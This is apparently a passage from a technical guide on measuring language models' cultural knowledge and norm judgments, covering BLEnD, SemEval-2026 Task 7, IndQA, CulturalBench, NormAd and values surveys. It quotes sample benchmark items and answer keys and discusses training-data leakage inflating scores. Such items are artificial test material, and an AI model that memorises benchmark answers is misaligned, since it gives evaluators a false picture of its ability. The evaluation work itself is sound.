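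CultureBank, also from 2024, collects views on cultural habits from TikTok and Reddit comments. Such posts are plentiful and recent, and they preserve disagreements that an official answer key would leave out. Myung and colleagues object that the comments are in English and that social media cannot fully capture how people live. They also say that StereoKG, an earlier collection based on questions posted on Twitter and Reddit, contains many inappropriate claims because its makers did too little filtering. Zhou and colleagues' argument about habits too ordinary to mention applies to social media too. Posts are therefore more useful for giving question writers ideas than for deciding which answers are right.

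An evaluator can use Wikidata, a free database that volunteers maintain, to look up clear-cut facts for many countries at once, such as their emergency numbers. A language model can then draft questions and propose answers where entries are missing, and residents can accept or correct the results. Checking takes less time than writing, so this method can cover more places for the same money. But Wikidata contains only facts that someone has entered, and the model's proposals will lean towards what it already knows. Residents may also approve a plausible answer without thinking of a better one. The evaluator can test for this by having a few residents answer some of the questions without seeing the proposals.

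### Public questions end up in training data

A model may have been trained on the questions and answers of any test published on the web, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. Myung and colleagues released BLEnD in 2024. Two years later, Ousidhoum and colleagues barred participants in the shared task from training on the data, but they could not control whether the developers of the underlying models had already done so.

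One team, king001, scored between 93.6 and 100 per cent on the short-answer questions for the places in the original release. It scored 97.8 per cent for Ethiopia in Amharic, compared with 35.4 per cent for GPT-4.1 without any additions. On the new places, the team averaged 59.5 per cent, the same as GPT-4.1. The organisers think it plausible that developers had trained GPT-5 and Gemini on the earlier data, so they report the results for the new places separately.

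The published answers could also have leaked through retrieval rather than training, since king001's system looked up passages in a collection of documents before answering, and that collection could have included them. Two other teams, K-NLPers and GUIR, scored 56 to 57 per cent on the old places and 54 to 55 on the new ones. These similar scores fit a leak into particular systems better than one that raised every score. Either way, the near-perfect results are weak evidence of what a model knows about Ethiopia.

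The new data protect only partly against leakage, because the answers are new but the questions were already public. A system that has memorised Mexican answers might reuse them for Ecuador. Once the new answers have been public for a year or two, they will have the same problem. An evaluator can keep part of a test private and collect fresh answers from time to time, which is necessary anyway because customs change. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in questions they cannot see. Branco and colleagues could object to the item about the main Thanksgiving dish in China only because BLEnD was public. Holding back a random fifth of the questions and publishing the rest would allow criticism, and a much higher score on the published questions would be a sign of leakage.

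### Questions kept because models failed them

Developers often discard easy questions because a test that every model passes cannot show progress. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of Indian culture built this way. For this test, 261 Indian experts wrote difficult questions, along with ideal answers and grading criteria. OpenAI put each question to its strongest models at the time, GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for part of the set, GPT-5, and kept only the questions that most of these models failed. The final set has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

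This kind of selection is unfair to the models used to make it. Suppose models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 draft questions correctly. Both are right on 450, only A is right on 150, only B is right on another 150, and both are wrong on 250. If the developer keeps the 400 questions that A failed, A scores 0 per cent on the finished test and B scores 37.5 per cent, although the two are equally good. Selection by a majority of several models has a similar but milder effect.

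OpenAI acknowledges that the selection could put its own models at a disadvantage and may distort the relative performance of GPT-5. It also states that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard", because the questions differ between languages. Both warnings are correct, but OpenAI still breaks the results down by language and compares GPT-5 with other companies' models on the same page.

The company plans instead to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models. This use is safer, but the way the questions were filtered distorts it too. The models used for filtering start with artificially low scores, so a successor that is no better overall but makes different mistakes will appear to have improved.

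Filtering does more damage to measurements of equity, because it can hide the gap an evaluator wants to find. Suppose the models can answer 80 of 100 draft questions in Hindi and 30 of 100 in Odia. Filtering out those questions leaves 20 in Hindi and 70 in Odia, and the models fail nearly all of them in both languages. Hindi and Odia speakers now appear to get equally bad service. Only the number of discarded questions still shows the gap, so an evaluator who filters should publish that number for each language. A better approach is to set aside a random sample of the drafts before any model sees them and use it for all comparisons between languages or companies.

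## Testing what a model knows when the culture is named

The most direct way to test cultural knowledge is to ask a model a question about a named place and compare its reply with the reference answer. This measures only explicit cultural knowledge, because the model is told which culture the question is about. The retailer in West Bengal could run such a test in an afternoon by asking a model the 200 questions one at a time and counting the replies that match the list. Choosing a question format and a matching rule is harder, since either can change a score by 30 points or more.

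Technical settings can matter just as much. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, tested eight models on the customs of the Igbo in southern Nigeria. For two OpenAI models that reason at length before answering, they limited each multiple-choice reply to 300 tokens (short pieces of text), and the reasoning often used up the whole limit. GPT-OSS 20B left 60.5 per cent of its multiple-choice prompts blank. The researchers scored every blank as an error, although the model was right on 97.0 per cent of the questions it did answer. When they raised the limit to 4,000 tokens for the larger model, it answered every question it had left blank. Evaluators should report empty replies separately from wrong ones.

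Naming a place is also pointless if the right answer doesn't depend on it. Uzor and colleagues told models to answer as someone from one of two Igbo states, Imo or Ebonyi, such as a professor or a married woman. A model's scores for the two states differed by at most 0.6 points. But the correct option was the same for both, so a model could score well without knowing anything specific to either state.

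### One question in four formats

In BLEnD, all five South Korean respondents named both Chuseok and Lunar New Year as holidays when families reunite. An evaluator could test that knowledge in any of these ways.

| Format | What the model sees | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | "On which holiday do South Korean families reunite?" with Thanksgiving, Bihu, Eid and Chuseok as options | 25 per cent |
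| True or false | Four separate statements, such as "South Korean families reunite at Bihu", all of which the model must judge correctly | 6.25 per cent |
| Short answer | The question alone | Close to zero |
| Grounded task | "I need to hold a staff meeting in Seoul in the second half of September 2026. Which days should I avoid?" | Close to zero |

A model given the list of options can succeed by elimination. If it links Thanksgiving with America, Bihu with Assam and Eid with Islam, it will pick Chuseok without knowing anything about it. The short question prevents this, but the evaluator then needs a complete list of acceptable answers. The grounded task, which sets the question in a realistic situation, is closest to what users ask. Its failures are the hardest to interpret, because a model may not know the date of Chuseok, may not realise that people travel for it, or may misread the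 request.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Uzor and colleagues asked the models all 296 questions in multiple-choice form, with four options each. For a sample of 59, the models also explained the custom in two to four sentences without seeing the options, and an Igbo linguist graded the explanations. On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0 per cent of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, chose the right option 97.2 per cent of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 26.0 per cent of the time. None of the other six gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were both well over a year old when the study appeared in October 2026.

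The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Explaining a custom is harder than recognising it, and a single person graded all the explanations. Some of the wrong options are also easy to dismiss. One question asks about a proverb on sharing resources, first in the extended family and then in the nuclear one. A wrong option, meant to represent a Western outlook, has resources "strictly divided into equal individual portions, disregarding family hierarchies". A reader who has never heard of the Igbo could guess that no traditional proverb teaches this. When the questions were in English, two of the models scored 99.0 and 99.5 per cent on multiple choice, which leaves almost no room to tell models apart. A simple check is to show a model the options without the question. If it still picks the right one much more than a quarter of the time, the options themselves reveal the answer.

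The order of the options matters too. When Uzor and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy fell significantly for four of the eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They tried only two orders, so they could not measure the full effect. An evaluator can ask each question with its options in several orders and average the results.

### Splitting a question into four statements

CulturalBench, first released in 2024, has an easy and a hard version of every question. It grew out of *CulturalTeaming* (2024), which describes an AI-assisted tool that guides people through repeated attempts to write questions a model will get wrong. In one-hour workshops, 45 annotators used the tool to write questions. The researchers reviewed these and kept 252, covering 34 cultures, as a first version of the benchmark. As with OpenAI's IndQA, a low score partly reflects the writers' success in finding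 gaps in models' knowledge.

The easy version is ordinary multiple choice. The hard version turns the four options into four statements, and the model gets credit for a question only if it judges all four correctly. The model sees one statement at a time, so it can't answer by elimination. The all-or-nothing rule is necessary because a model that always replies "false" would otherwise get three out of four statements right. The format also allows questions with several right answers. For example, Chuseok and Lunar New Year can both be correct for South Korea, but a multiple-choice question would have to leave one out.

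In the original tests, people scored about 92 per cent, and GPT-4o, the best model, scored 61.5 per cent on the hard version. The scoring accounts for much of the model's low score, because a question counts as correct only if the model judges all four statements correctly. A model that judges each statement correctly 89 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right about 63 per cent of the time (0.89⁴). The same rule would lower human scores, so the comparison is fair only if the people also judged the statements one by one. The format doesn't explain differences between regions, though, and the 2024 models did consistently worse on questions about South America and the Middle East.

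### Short answers and options in SemEval-2026 Task 7

The shared task run by Ousidhoum and colleagues had a short-answer track in the local language and in English, and a multiple-choice track in English only. As a baseline, the organisers tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, with simple instructions and no other help. On the places added for 2026, it averaged 59.5 per cent on short answers and 92.7 per cent on multiple choice. Its scores for eight of those places were as follows.

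| Place | Short answers, local language | Short answers, English | Multiple choice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | – | 72.0 | 90.3 |
| Bulgaria | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Ecuador | 53.2 | 61.2 | 99.2 |
| Egypt | 64.6 | 58.2 | 94.3 |
| France | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Ireland | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Japan | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

Within the same project, the question format can change which country a model seems to serve worse. On short-answer questions in English, GPT-4.1 scored 15 points higher for Australia than for Bulgaria, but on multiple-choice questions it scored 9 points lower for Australia. This is probably partly because the wrong options come from other countries, and British or American habits are plausible in Australia, while many foreign habits are easy to rule out for Bulgaria. The two tracks also differ slightly in content, because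 annotators flagged multiple-choice questions with two right options for removal.

Multiple choice also makes the gaps between places look smaller. In English, the best and worst places in the table are 29 points apart on short answers but 14 apart on multiple choice, where most scores are above 90 and leave little room for a gap. Across all the new data, GPT-4.1's short-answer scores ranged from 31.2 per cent for Morocco in Moroccan Arabic to 85.2 per cent for Singapore in English.

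Asking in the local language raises scores in some places and lowers them in others. Thirteen of the new places have one local language to compare with English. In eight of them GPT-4.1 did better in the local language, by as much as 12 points in Japan. In the other five it did better in English, by 19 points in Ireland. Another entry, K-NLPers, in which several models debate the answer, scored about 54 to 55 per cent for Ireland in both languages, so GPT-4.1's low score in Irish probably has more to do with its command of Irish than with the questions. In Singapore, GPT-4.1 scored 85.2 per cent in English, 80.8 in Mandarin, 76.6 in Malay and 65.2 in Tamil, but each language had its own five respondents, so the accepted answers may differ too.

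The best entry on short answers, king001, only matched GPT-4.1 on the new places, although it used the newer GPT-5.2 and looked up documents. Missing knowledge may not be the whole explanation, since a local person outside the panels would also lose marks for naming an ordinary breakfast that none of the five respondents mentioned. The organisers give no score for such people, so nobody can say how far 59.5 per cent is from a good result. A few residents who had no part in writing the key could take the test to provide that comparison.

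### When exact matching rejects a right answer

Both the baseline and the entries lost some marks because the grading software uses exact matching, which compares the words of a reply with the accepted answers. Ousidhoum and colleagues make this less strict by reducing words to their dictionary forms or stems in languages such as Arabic, and by removing accents in French, Spanish and Greek, but it is still strict. For example, one question asks for the time, such as 20:00, when people typically have dinner. If the respondents said 19:00 and 20:00, the software will mark 19:30 wrong, although almost everyone in the country would accept it.

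Exact matching can mark a correct Persian answer wrong because it is written differently from the reference answer. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the common variations. The word for bread is "nan" in formal writing and "nun" in informal writing. Writers may use Persian, Arabic or Western digits, or spell a number out. Some letters have Arabic and Persian forms that look alike but are encoded as different characters. Writers can also join the parts of a verb or separate them with a narrow space. These differences don't reflect knowledge of Iran, yet any of them can lose a model a mark. Models lose far fewer marks this way in a language with one settled spelling. Exact matching can therefore make a model seem to know less about one culture than another when the difference comes from the writing systems.

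Ousidhoum and colleagues decided against the obvious remedy of accepting replies that mean nearly the same as the reference answer, because a reply to a cultural question can be close in meaning and still wrong. In their example, about breakfast, a croissant is similar to bread or cake but is not the same answer.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tried the remedy anyway, using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They accepted a reply when its similarity to a reference answer passed a threshold of 0.85. The table gives their results for three models on BLEnD's Persian questions, along with the verdicts of GPT-5 as a model judge.

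| Model | Exact matching | GPT-5 as judge | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 79.4 | 81.6 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 73.2 | 71.9 | 84.7 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 25.0 | 23.5 | 72.0 |

Claude's lead of 6 points over GPT-5 almost disappears under similarity scoring, so whether Claude appears better depends on the grading method. To compare the methods, three people graded 70 of GPT-5's replies. The similarity score matched the majority grade 95.1 per cent of the time, and the model judge 82.4 per cent. Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that similarity is the better measure. But more than 85 per cent of the human grades were "correct", so a rule that accepted every reply would also have matched them most of the time. No one graded by hand the replies of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model whose score is low under the other two methods but nearly triples under similarity. The simplest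 explanation is that the similarity rule accepts many wrong answers.

Their results on two further sets of Persian questions are best left aside, because the similarity score is exactly 5.000 points higher than the judge's score in 29 of the 30 model results. Two independent measurements would not produce that gap so consistently.

A safer method for a test the size of the retailer's is to use software to standardise digits, letters and spacing, then apply exact matching, and have a local reader check every rejected reply. If exact matching accepts 142 replies, the reader has 58 left to check, which takes perhaps an hour. On larger tests, the reader can check a random sample of rejected replies in each language to estimate how many right answers the software missed. The correction can be larger than the differences between leading models, as was the 18-point correction for one team's Persian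 answers in the shared task.

### Using knowledge in a realistic task

A model may know when a festival falls and still give bad advice about it. *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use such knowledge, with 2,610 items in 14 languages about 51 countries and regions. Each item describes a situation and asks a question with a short, objective answer. In one Chinese item, the model must work out which festival falls in late August, recall its customs and what different flowers symbolise, and give suitable advice.

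Lin and colleagues tested eight top-ranked models from an August 2025 public ranking, in 15 configurations. GPT-4o compared each reply with the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.48 per cent. Without web search it scored 37.89 per cent, close to GPT-5 (37.59) and Claude Opus 4 (36.70). The best open model, from Alibaba's Qwen series, scored 23.68 per cent. Web search made almost no difference to the Qwen models' scores, so access to the facts did not guarantee better answers.

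The scores are low partly because of how the team built the test. They tried each draft question on three older models and, if two or more answered correctly, asked annotators to make it harder where they could. Annotators could, for example, replace a familiar subject such as Hong Kong with an obscure one such as the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. The team also removed every question that all 15 configurations got right. A score of 44 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often Gemini would fail an ordinary user, but the scores can still be used to compare models.

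The sources of the items are a further weakness. The team found some of them in posts on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, by searching in Chinese for material about other countries. The annotators for Japanese, Korean, Spanish and English were Chinese speakers who had studied those languages, and the one for Japanese had lived in Japan for a year. Japanese was among the languages in which models did worst. Since nobody from Japan wrote or checked those items, a Japanese reader might accept some of the answers that were marked wrong.

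CulturALL also differs from the other tests here because its writers removed explicit hints, so a model often has to infer the place from the language or story details. That may explain why Gemini's score fell by 8 points, to 36.40 per cent, when the items were translated into English. Lin and colleagues suggest that translation weakens the cultural context. The SemEval questions, by contrast, keep the country's name in the English version, and switching to English has no consistent effect.

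All these scores are from models that have since been replaced, and newer ones can be much better. In *PUMA* (2026), a Polish test with images and documents from August 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36 on contemporary life in Poland and Claude Fable 5 scored 62. Realistic tasks were still difficult for other recent models. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a September test of reasoning about food, GPT-5 at high effort scored 57.1 per cent and Claude 4.6 scored 56.1, where guessing would give 25. When the models chose the wrong cuisine, they were no more likely than chance to choose a related one.

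To find out why a model fails a realistic task, an evaluator can ask it separately for the facts the task depends on. A model that books the Seoul meeting for 25 September may not know that Chuseok falls on that day in 2026. If it gives the correct date when asked, and also knows that many people travel home for the holiday, then it failed to use what it knew.

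## Testing judgments of acceptable behaviour

A model that knows the date of Chuseok may still misjudge how a guest should behave at the family meal. Researchers usually test this by describing a small scene and asking the model whether what someone did was acceptable. The best-known such test is NormAd, an etiquette benchmark by Rao and colleagues that now has 2,615 stories from 75 countries. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues found a fault in it that anyone writing a similar test could easily repeat.

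### One story at three levels of context

Rao and colleagues took their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with members of each community. They used GPT-4 Turbo to turn the norms into stories about eating, visiting, gifts and basic manners that don't reveal where they take place. The model being tested is given a story with some context and answers "yes" (acceptable), "no" or "neither".

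In one story, Michael has dinner at his friend Tom's house and clears his plate to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model judges whether this is acceptable, given one of three kinds of context.

| Level | Context | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rule | Leaving a little food on the plate is correct, because it signals abundance and appreciation | See that Michael broke the rule |
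| Value and country | Egypt; respect for the effort the host put into the meal | Recall which Egyptian custom expresses this value, then judge Michael by it |
| Country alone | Egypt | Recall that Egypt has a custom about clearing the plate, then judge Michael by it |

The right answer is "no" each time. A model that is given the rule mostly has to read carefully. The value could even mislead a model, since in many places an empty plate is a compliment to the cook.

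### The first results

Rao and colleagues released the test in April 2024 with 2,633 stories and published it at a conference in April 2025. The later, corrected release has 2,615 stories. When given the rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6 per cent and Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 81.8 per cent. The best models scored 59 to 63 per cent when given a value and a country, and 51 to 56 per cent when given only a country.

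People did much better than the models. Two graduate students scored 95.6 per cent on 480 stories when given the rule. Three students each from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6 per cent when given a value and the name of their own country, though on only 12 stories per country. Nobody was tested with the country name alone, where the models scored lowest, so there is no human score to compare with those results.

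Models did best when the action was acceptable and worst when the right answer was "neither". Even when given the rule, the stronger models got only about 42 per cent of the "neither" stories right, compared with 98 per cent for the students. Rao and colleagues suspected that models are overconfident and too ready to agree. The stronger models also did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, and most did worst on gifts, where customs can depend on the number or colour of the flowers.

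The answer key was checked less thoroughly than its coverage of 75 countries suggests. Paid workers in the United States, Mexico and India reviewed 300 stories from all 75 countries and confirmed 87 per cent of the labels. They compared the stories with the text of the Cultural Atlas and were told they needed no knowledge of the countries. Their approval shows that the stories match the Atlas, which by Rao and colleagues' account records only the dominant customs of each country.

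### Two decisions in one answer

Of the 2,615 stories, 943 have the answer "yes", 875 "no" and 797 "neither". Singh and colleagues started their audit from how the "neither" stories were made. Each has a rule that comes from a different part of the Inglehart–Welzel map of values and is unrelated to what happens in the story. In one, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, and the rule is to dress neatly and avoid old clothes. The rule doesn't cover greetings, so the right answer is "neither".

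This works when the prompt includes the rule. At the country level, the prompt includes only Maria's behaviour and the word "Peru", which is an incidental label because the story was written for Austria. Most people would say that greeting and thanking a host is acceptable in Peru, but the expected answer is still "neither" because of a rule about clothes that is no longer in the prompt. GPT-5.6 gave the expected answer when the prompt included the rule, but not at the other two levels.

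Each answer therefore combines applicability (whether a norm is relevant to the action) with conformity (whether the action follows it). The prompt includes "neither" as an option but doesn't define it, so it could mean that the norm is irrelevant or that the case is ambiguous.

To separate the decisions, Singh and colleagues asked two questions. The first was only whether the context bears on the action, and they told the model not to judge acceptability. The second was whether the action was acceptable. They allowed only "yes" or "no" and scored the answers on the 1,818 stories to which the rule applies. They put both questions to five small open models and two much stronger commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

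### Youden's J

Accuracy is a poor measure for questions like these, because a model can score well by always giving the more common answer. Singh and colleagues instead use Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. It equals sensitivity (the share of positive cases that a test correctly identifies) plus specificity (the share of negative cases that it correctly identifies), minus 1.

Suppose a model is tested on 200 stories. The rule does not apply in 80 of them, and the model classifies 60 of these correctly, a sensitivity of 60/80 = 0.75. The rule does apply in the other 120, and the model classifies 108 of these correctly, a specificity of 108/120 = 0.90. Then J = 0.75 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.65. A model that always answered "applies" would have an accuracy of 120/200 = 60 per cent, but its J would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A perfect model has a J of 1, guessing gives 0 on average, and a negative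 J is worse than guessing.

### What the separate questions found

The table gives averages over the seven models. The first two rows come from NormAd's original question. Recall of "neither" is the share of the 797 "neither" stories that the models labelled correctly.

| Measure | Stated rule | Value and country | Country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.784 | 0.612 | 0.546 |
| Recall of "neither" | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
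| Applicability (J) | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
| Conformity (J) | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

Accuracy falls mainly because the models stop recognising the "neither" stories. When given only a country name, they judge applicability at close to chance but conformity well above chance. From the accuracy row alone, a reader would probably conclude that models know little about the manners of most countries.

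Gemini 3.8's results show how misleading that can be. At the country level it never correctly answered "neither", so it could not have scored more than 69.5 per cent, the share of stories with a "yes" or "no" answer. It scored 65.3 per cent, which means it was right on about 94 per cent of those stories, whose answers don't depend on a missing rule.

The applicability figure of 0.045 should be read with the same caution, because it is better evidence of a fault in the test than of a weakness in the models. At the country level, the separate question is whether Peru's norms bear on how Maria behaves. Peru surely has norms about greeting a host, so a well-informed Peruvian would say that they do, but this answer would be wrong according to the key. Singh and colleagues say that the benchmark's question is less answerable here, and do not claim that people would do better.

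Conformity is easier to interpret, and it shows real differences between models. The test includes 22 stories in which someone breaks a Latin American custom about gifts. With only the country named, GPT-5.6 accepted 19 of these violations and Gemini 3.8 accepted one. Counting rejected violations is not enough, however, because Ministral-3B, the weakest model, accepted only two but also rejected about 90 per cent of the acceptable actions in the test as a whole. Its J for conformity was 0.098, compared with 0.878 for Gemini.

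A model may confuse whether a rule applies with whether an action is acceptable, even when asked about each separately. A rule about leaving food on the plate applies to Michael's dinner whether he follows it or breaks it, so a model that distinguishes the two questions should answer "does not apply" equally often for acceptable and unacceptable actions. When the rule was stated, the two commercial models' rates differed by at most one percentage point. The five small models answered "does not apply" more often when the action broke the rule, by an average of 38 points (range 6 to 60). They seem to have treated "this is wrong" and "this rule is irrelevant" as nearly the same.

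Singh and colleagues call this difference the conflation gap. When they asked one small model, Gemma-4B, to write a short reason before answering, its gap fell from 56 points to 15. They suspect that small models are limited in what they can represent, but the study included only two stronger models, so they cannot separate the effects of size, training and reasoning.

### Why rewording does not repair the question

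One possible remedy is to keep the single question and explain what "neither" means. Singh and colleagues tried four rewordings. The table gives the recall of "neither" and the accuracy on the "yes" and "no" stories, again averaged over the seven models.

| Wording | "Neither", rule stated | "Neither", country alone | Yes/no, rule stated | Yes/no, country alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
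| Vague extra clause | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| "Neither" defined | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| All three answers defined | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Four combined answers | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

The vague clause was a control that told models to choose "neither" if the case was not clearly one or the other, without defining "neither". At the country level, it did slightly better than the real definition. Part of the improvement therefore comes from explicitly allowing models to answer "neither", however they interpret it.

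The last wording asked models to choose between four sentences that combined relevance with acceptability. At the country level, its J is only 0.69 − 0.59 = 0.10, because recall was 0.69 but models also answered "not relevant" for 59 per cent of the stories where a norm did apply. The country-level prompt leaves out the rule, and rewording the question cannot make up for that.

When the rule was stated, rewording the question worked better than the audit's conclusions suggest. Defining all three answers raised the recall of "neither" from 0.47 to 0.73 without worsening results on the other stories. The reworded question's J for spotting irrelevant rules was 0.68, slightly above the separate question's 0.63. An evaluator who always states the rule could reasonably keep one well-defined question, but separate questions have the advantage of letting them measure the conflation gap.

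Singh and colleagues recommend reporting a separate result for each decision and the conflation gap, and keeping the old three-way accuracy only for comparison with earlier work. They want any successor to the benchmark to publish a label for applicability, define every answer, and score conformity only under a stated rule. They examined only one benchmark and did not have people label the stories again, so nobody yet knows how many similar tests have the same fault.

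Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the same faulty condition in *AwarenessBench*. Their 150-question test of cultural norms is based on NormAd's stories, but it names only the country and leaves "neither" undefined. They removed every question that three baseline models all answered correctly. Since models almost never answer "neither" when given only the country, this filter probably removed far more "yes" and "no" stories and left a larger share of the faulty "neither" stories. They report that models beat guessing only modestly on cultural norms and take this as a sign of uneven progress in awareness, but the way the test was built could explain much of the result.

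### Stating the rule or only the country

A test writer must first decide how much to tell the model. Stating the norm in the prompt tests whether the model can apply it. That suits a company that plans to put its own etiquette guide in the prompt, but it doesn't measure what the model already knows. Naming only the country tests both knowledge and application, which is closer to ordinary use, although many users will reveal their country only through hints.

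The most informative design tests each story twice, once with the rule and once with only the country. In the audit, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 judged conformity equally well when they were given the rule, with a J of 0.96 or 0.97. With only the country, J fell to 0.88 for Gemini and 0.57 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 could apply these rules when it was given them, so its problem was failing to recall them or to recognise that they were relevant.

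The norms stated in a test also have to be correct. *VideoNorms* (2025) had people correct machine-drafted descriptions of norms in television shows, and they changed 18 to 26 per cent of the entries for American shows and 42 to 53 per cent for Chinese ones. A test that relies on a model's drafts will probably contain more errors for the cultures the model has learned least about, and will then score other models lower for disagreeing with those errors.

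If the prompt names only a country, "neither" needs a definition that a resident could apply knowing only the country. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by a team that includes some of NormAd's creators, solves this by defining the third answer as behaviour that carries no particular meaning in that country. The test uses pairs of pictures from 16 countries. In one picture of a Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate decorated with four fish, which is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death". In the other, the plate has three fish, which nobody would mind.

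A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, which would happen about 11 per cent of the time by guessing. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested, scored 25.3 per cent. When Yerukola and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, the top score rose to 45.3 per cent, so poor vision explains only part of the difficulty. The third answer now makes sense, but a model must still use a single answer to judge both whether the behaviour matters and whether it is appropriate.

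### Asking one question or two

For Michael's dinner, the two questions could be "Do people in Egypt mind whether a guest clears the plate?" and "Was it acceptable for Michael to clear his?" The evaluator scores the second question only where residents have confirmed that a custom exists. This doubles the number of prompts but adds little work compared with collecting the residents' answers.

Asking about each country separately can introduce errors of its own. *ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 models could identify who a norm applies to, using 3,323 norms that are either universal, such as the ban on torture, or specific to one culture. When models had to label each norm as universal or culture-specific, the main error was to label universal norms as culture-specific, which GPT-4.1 did 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked about each candidate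 country separately, the main error was to apply a culture-specific norm to a wrong country as well as the right one. The worst model did this for 33 per cent of the culture-specific norms.

Some of those errors may be correct answers. One of the specific norms, against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, is listed with China as its source. Japan has the same taboo, but the scoring counts "yes" for any country other than the source as a mistake. A test that asks about countries one at a time needs an answer key for each country, which means asking people there.

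### When local people disagree

People often disagree even about ordinary manners. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about scenes in which a custom conflicts with someone's personal preference. People agreed least when they judged scenes set in their own country. A panel of outsiders can therefore make a norm look more settled than it is.

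Borah and colleagues also asked people separately what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. Brazilians and Indians were more willing to follow a preference than they thought appropriate, while Americans and South Africans showed a slight difference in the opposite direction. A norm test should ask about appropriateness, since people may know a custom and still ignore it.

Some benchmarks handle disagreement by dropping the contested items. Yerukola and colleagues required a majority of three local annotators to agree on each label, and after this and other checks they kept 3,272 of 8,456 pairs. Many of the rejected pairs may have had bad pictures, so the number rejected does not measure disagreement. Liang and colleagues also required two votes out of three, but they released the individual votes, so others can apply a stricter rule.

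*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) argues that a majority label erases disagreement within the community, and recommends scoring models in three ways: against the majority, against the shares of opinion and against each annotator. Suppose 60 per cent of residents find an action acceptable. A model that answers "acceptable" is right by the first method and agrees with 60 per cent of people by the third. If it also estimates that 95 per cent of residents would accept the action, it is 35 points too high by the second. Borah and colleagues found that models often chose the majority's answer, but the variation in their answers was only weakly related to how divided people were, with a correlation of 0.24 at best.

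A rating scale avoids forcing people to answer "yes" or "no". *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated the acceptability of 150 scenes, such as laughing at a funeral, from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict each society's average ratings. The predictions varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour (average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33), although they did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper.

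A test with yes-or-no answers could miss this failure, because a model can correctly judge what is acceptable in every society and still understate the differences between them. Most of the survey's respondents were students and the samples were not representative, though averages for students alone were nearly the same. Averages also hide division within a society, since one near zero could mean that nobody cares or that half the people object strongly. The full spread of ratings would distinguish the two, so an evaluator who can recruit a few dozen respondents per place should keep it.

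With only five respondents, the spread of answers is too rough to score against, so it is safer to drop contested items. As with questions dropped for being too easy, the evaluator should publish how many items each country lost, because the remaining items cover less of life in countries where people disagree more.

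## Comparing a model's answers with values surveys

Questions of value, such as whether abortion is justifiable, have no right answer to check against, so researchers put questions from an international survey to a model and calculate how close its answers are to those of each country's respondents. Most use the World Values Survey. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that the latest wave covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The method costs little and covers many countries at once, but its results are less precise than they look.

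### Two early versions

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built GlobalOpinionQA from 353 World Values Survey questions and 2,203 questions from the Pew Research Center's global surveys. For each question, they compared the probabilities that a model from the AI company Anthropic gave to all the options with the shares of people in a country who chose them.

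Their measure of similarity is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. If P is the model's distribution, Q the country's and M the average of the two, the distance is

√( ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M) ),

where each sum runs over the options. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For example, one question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41.2 per cent of Americans and 83.1 per cent of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the similarity is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia. A country's overall score is the average over all questions.

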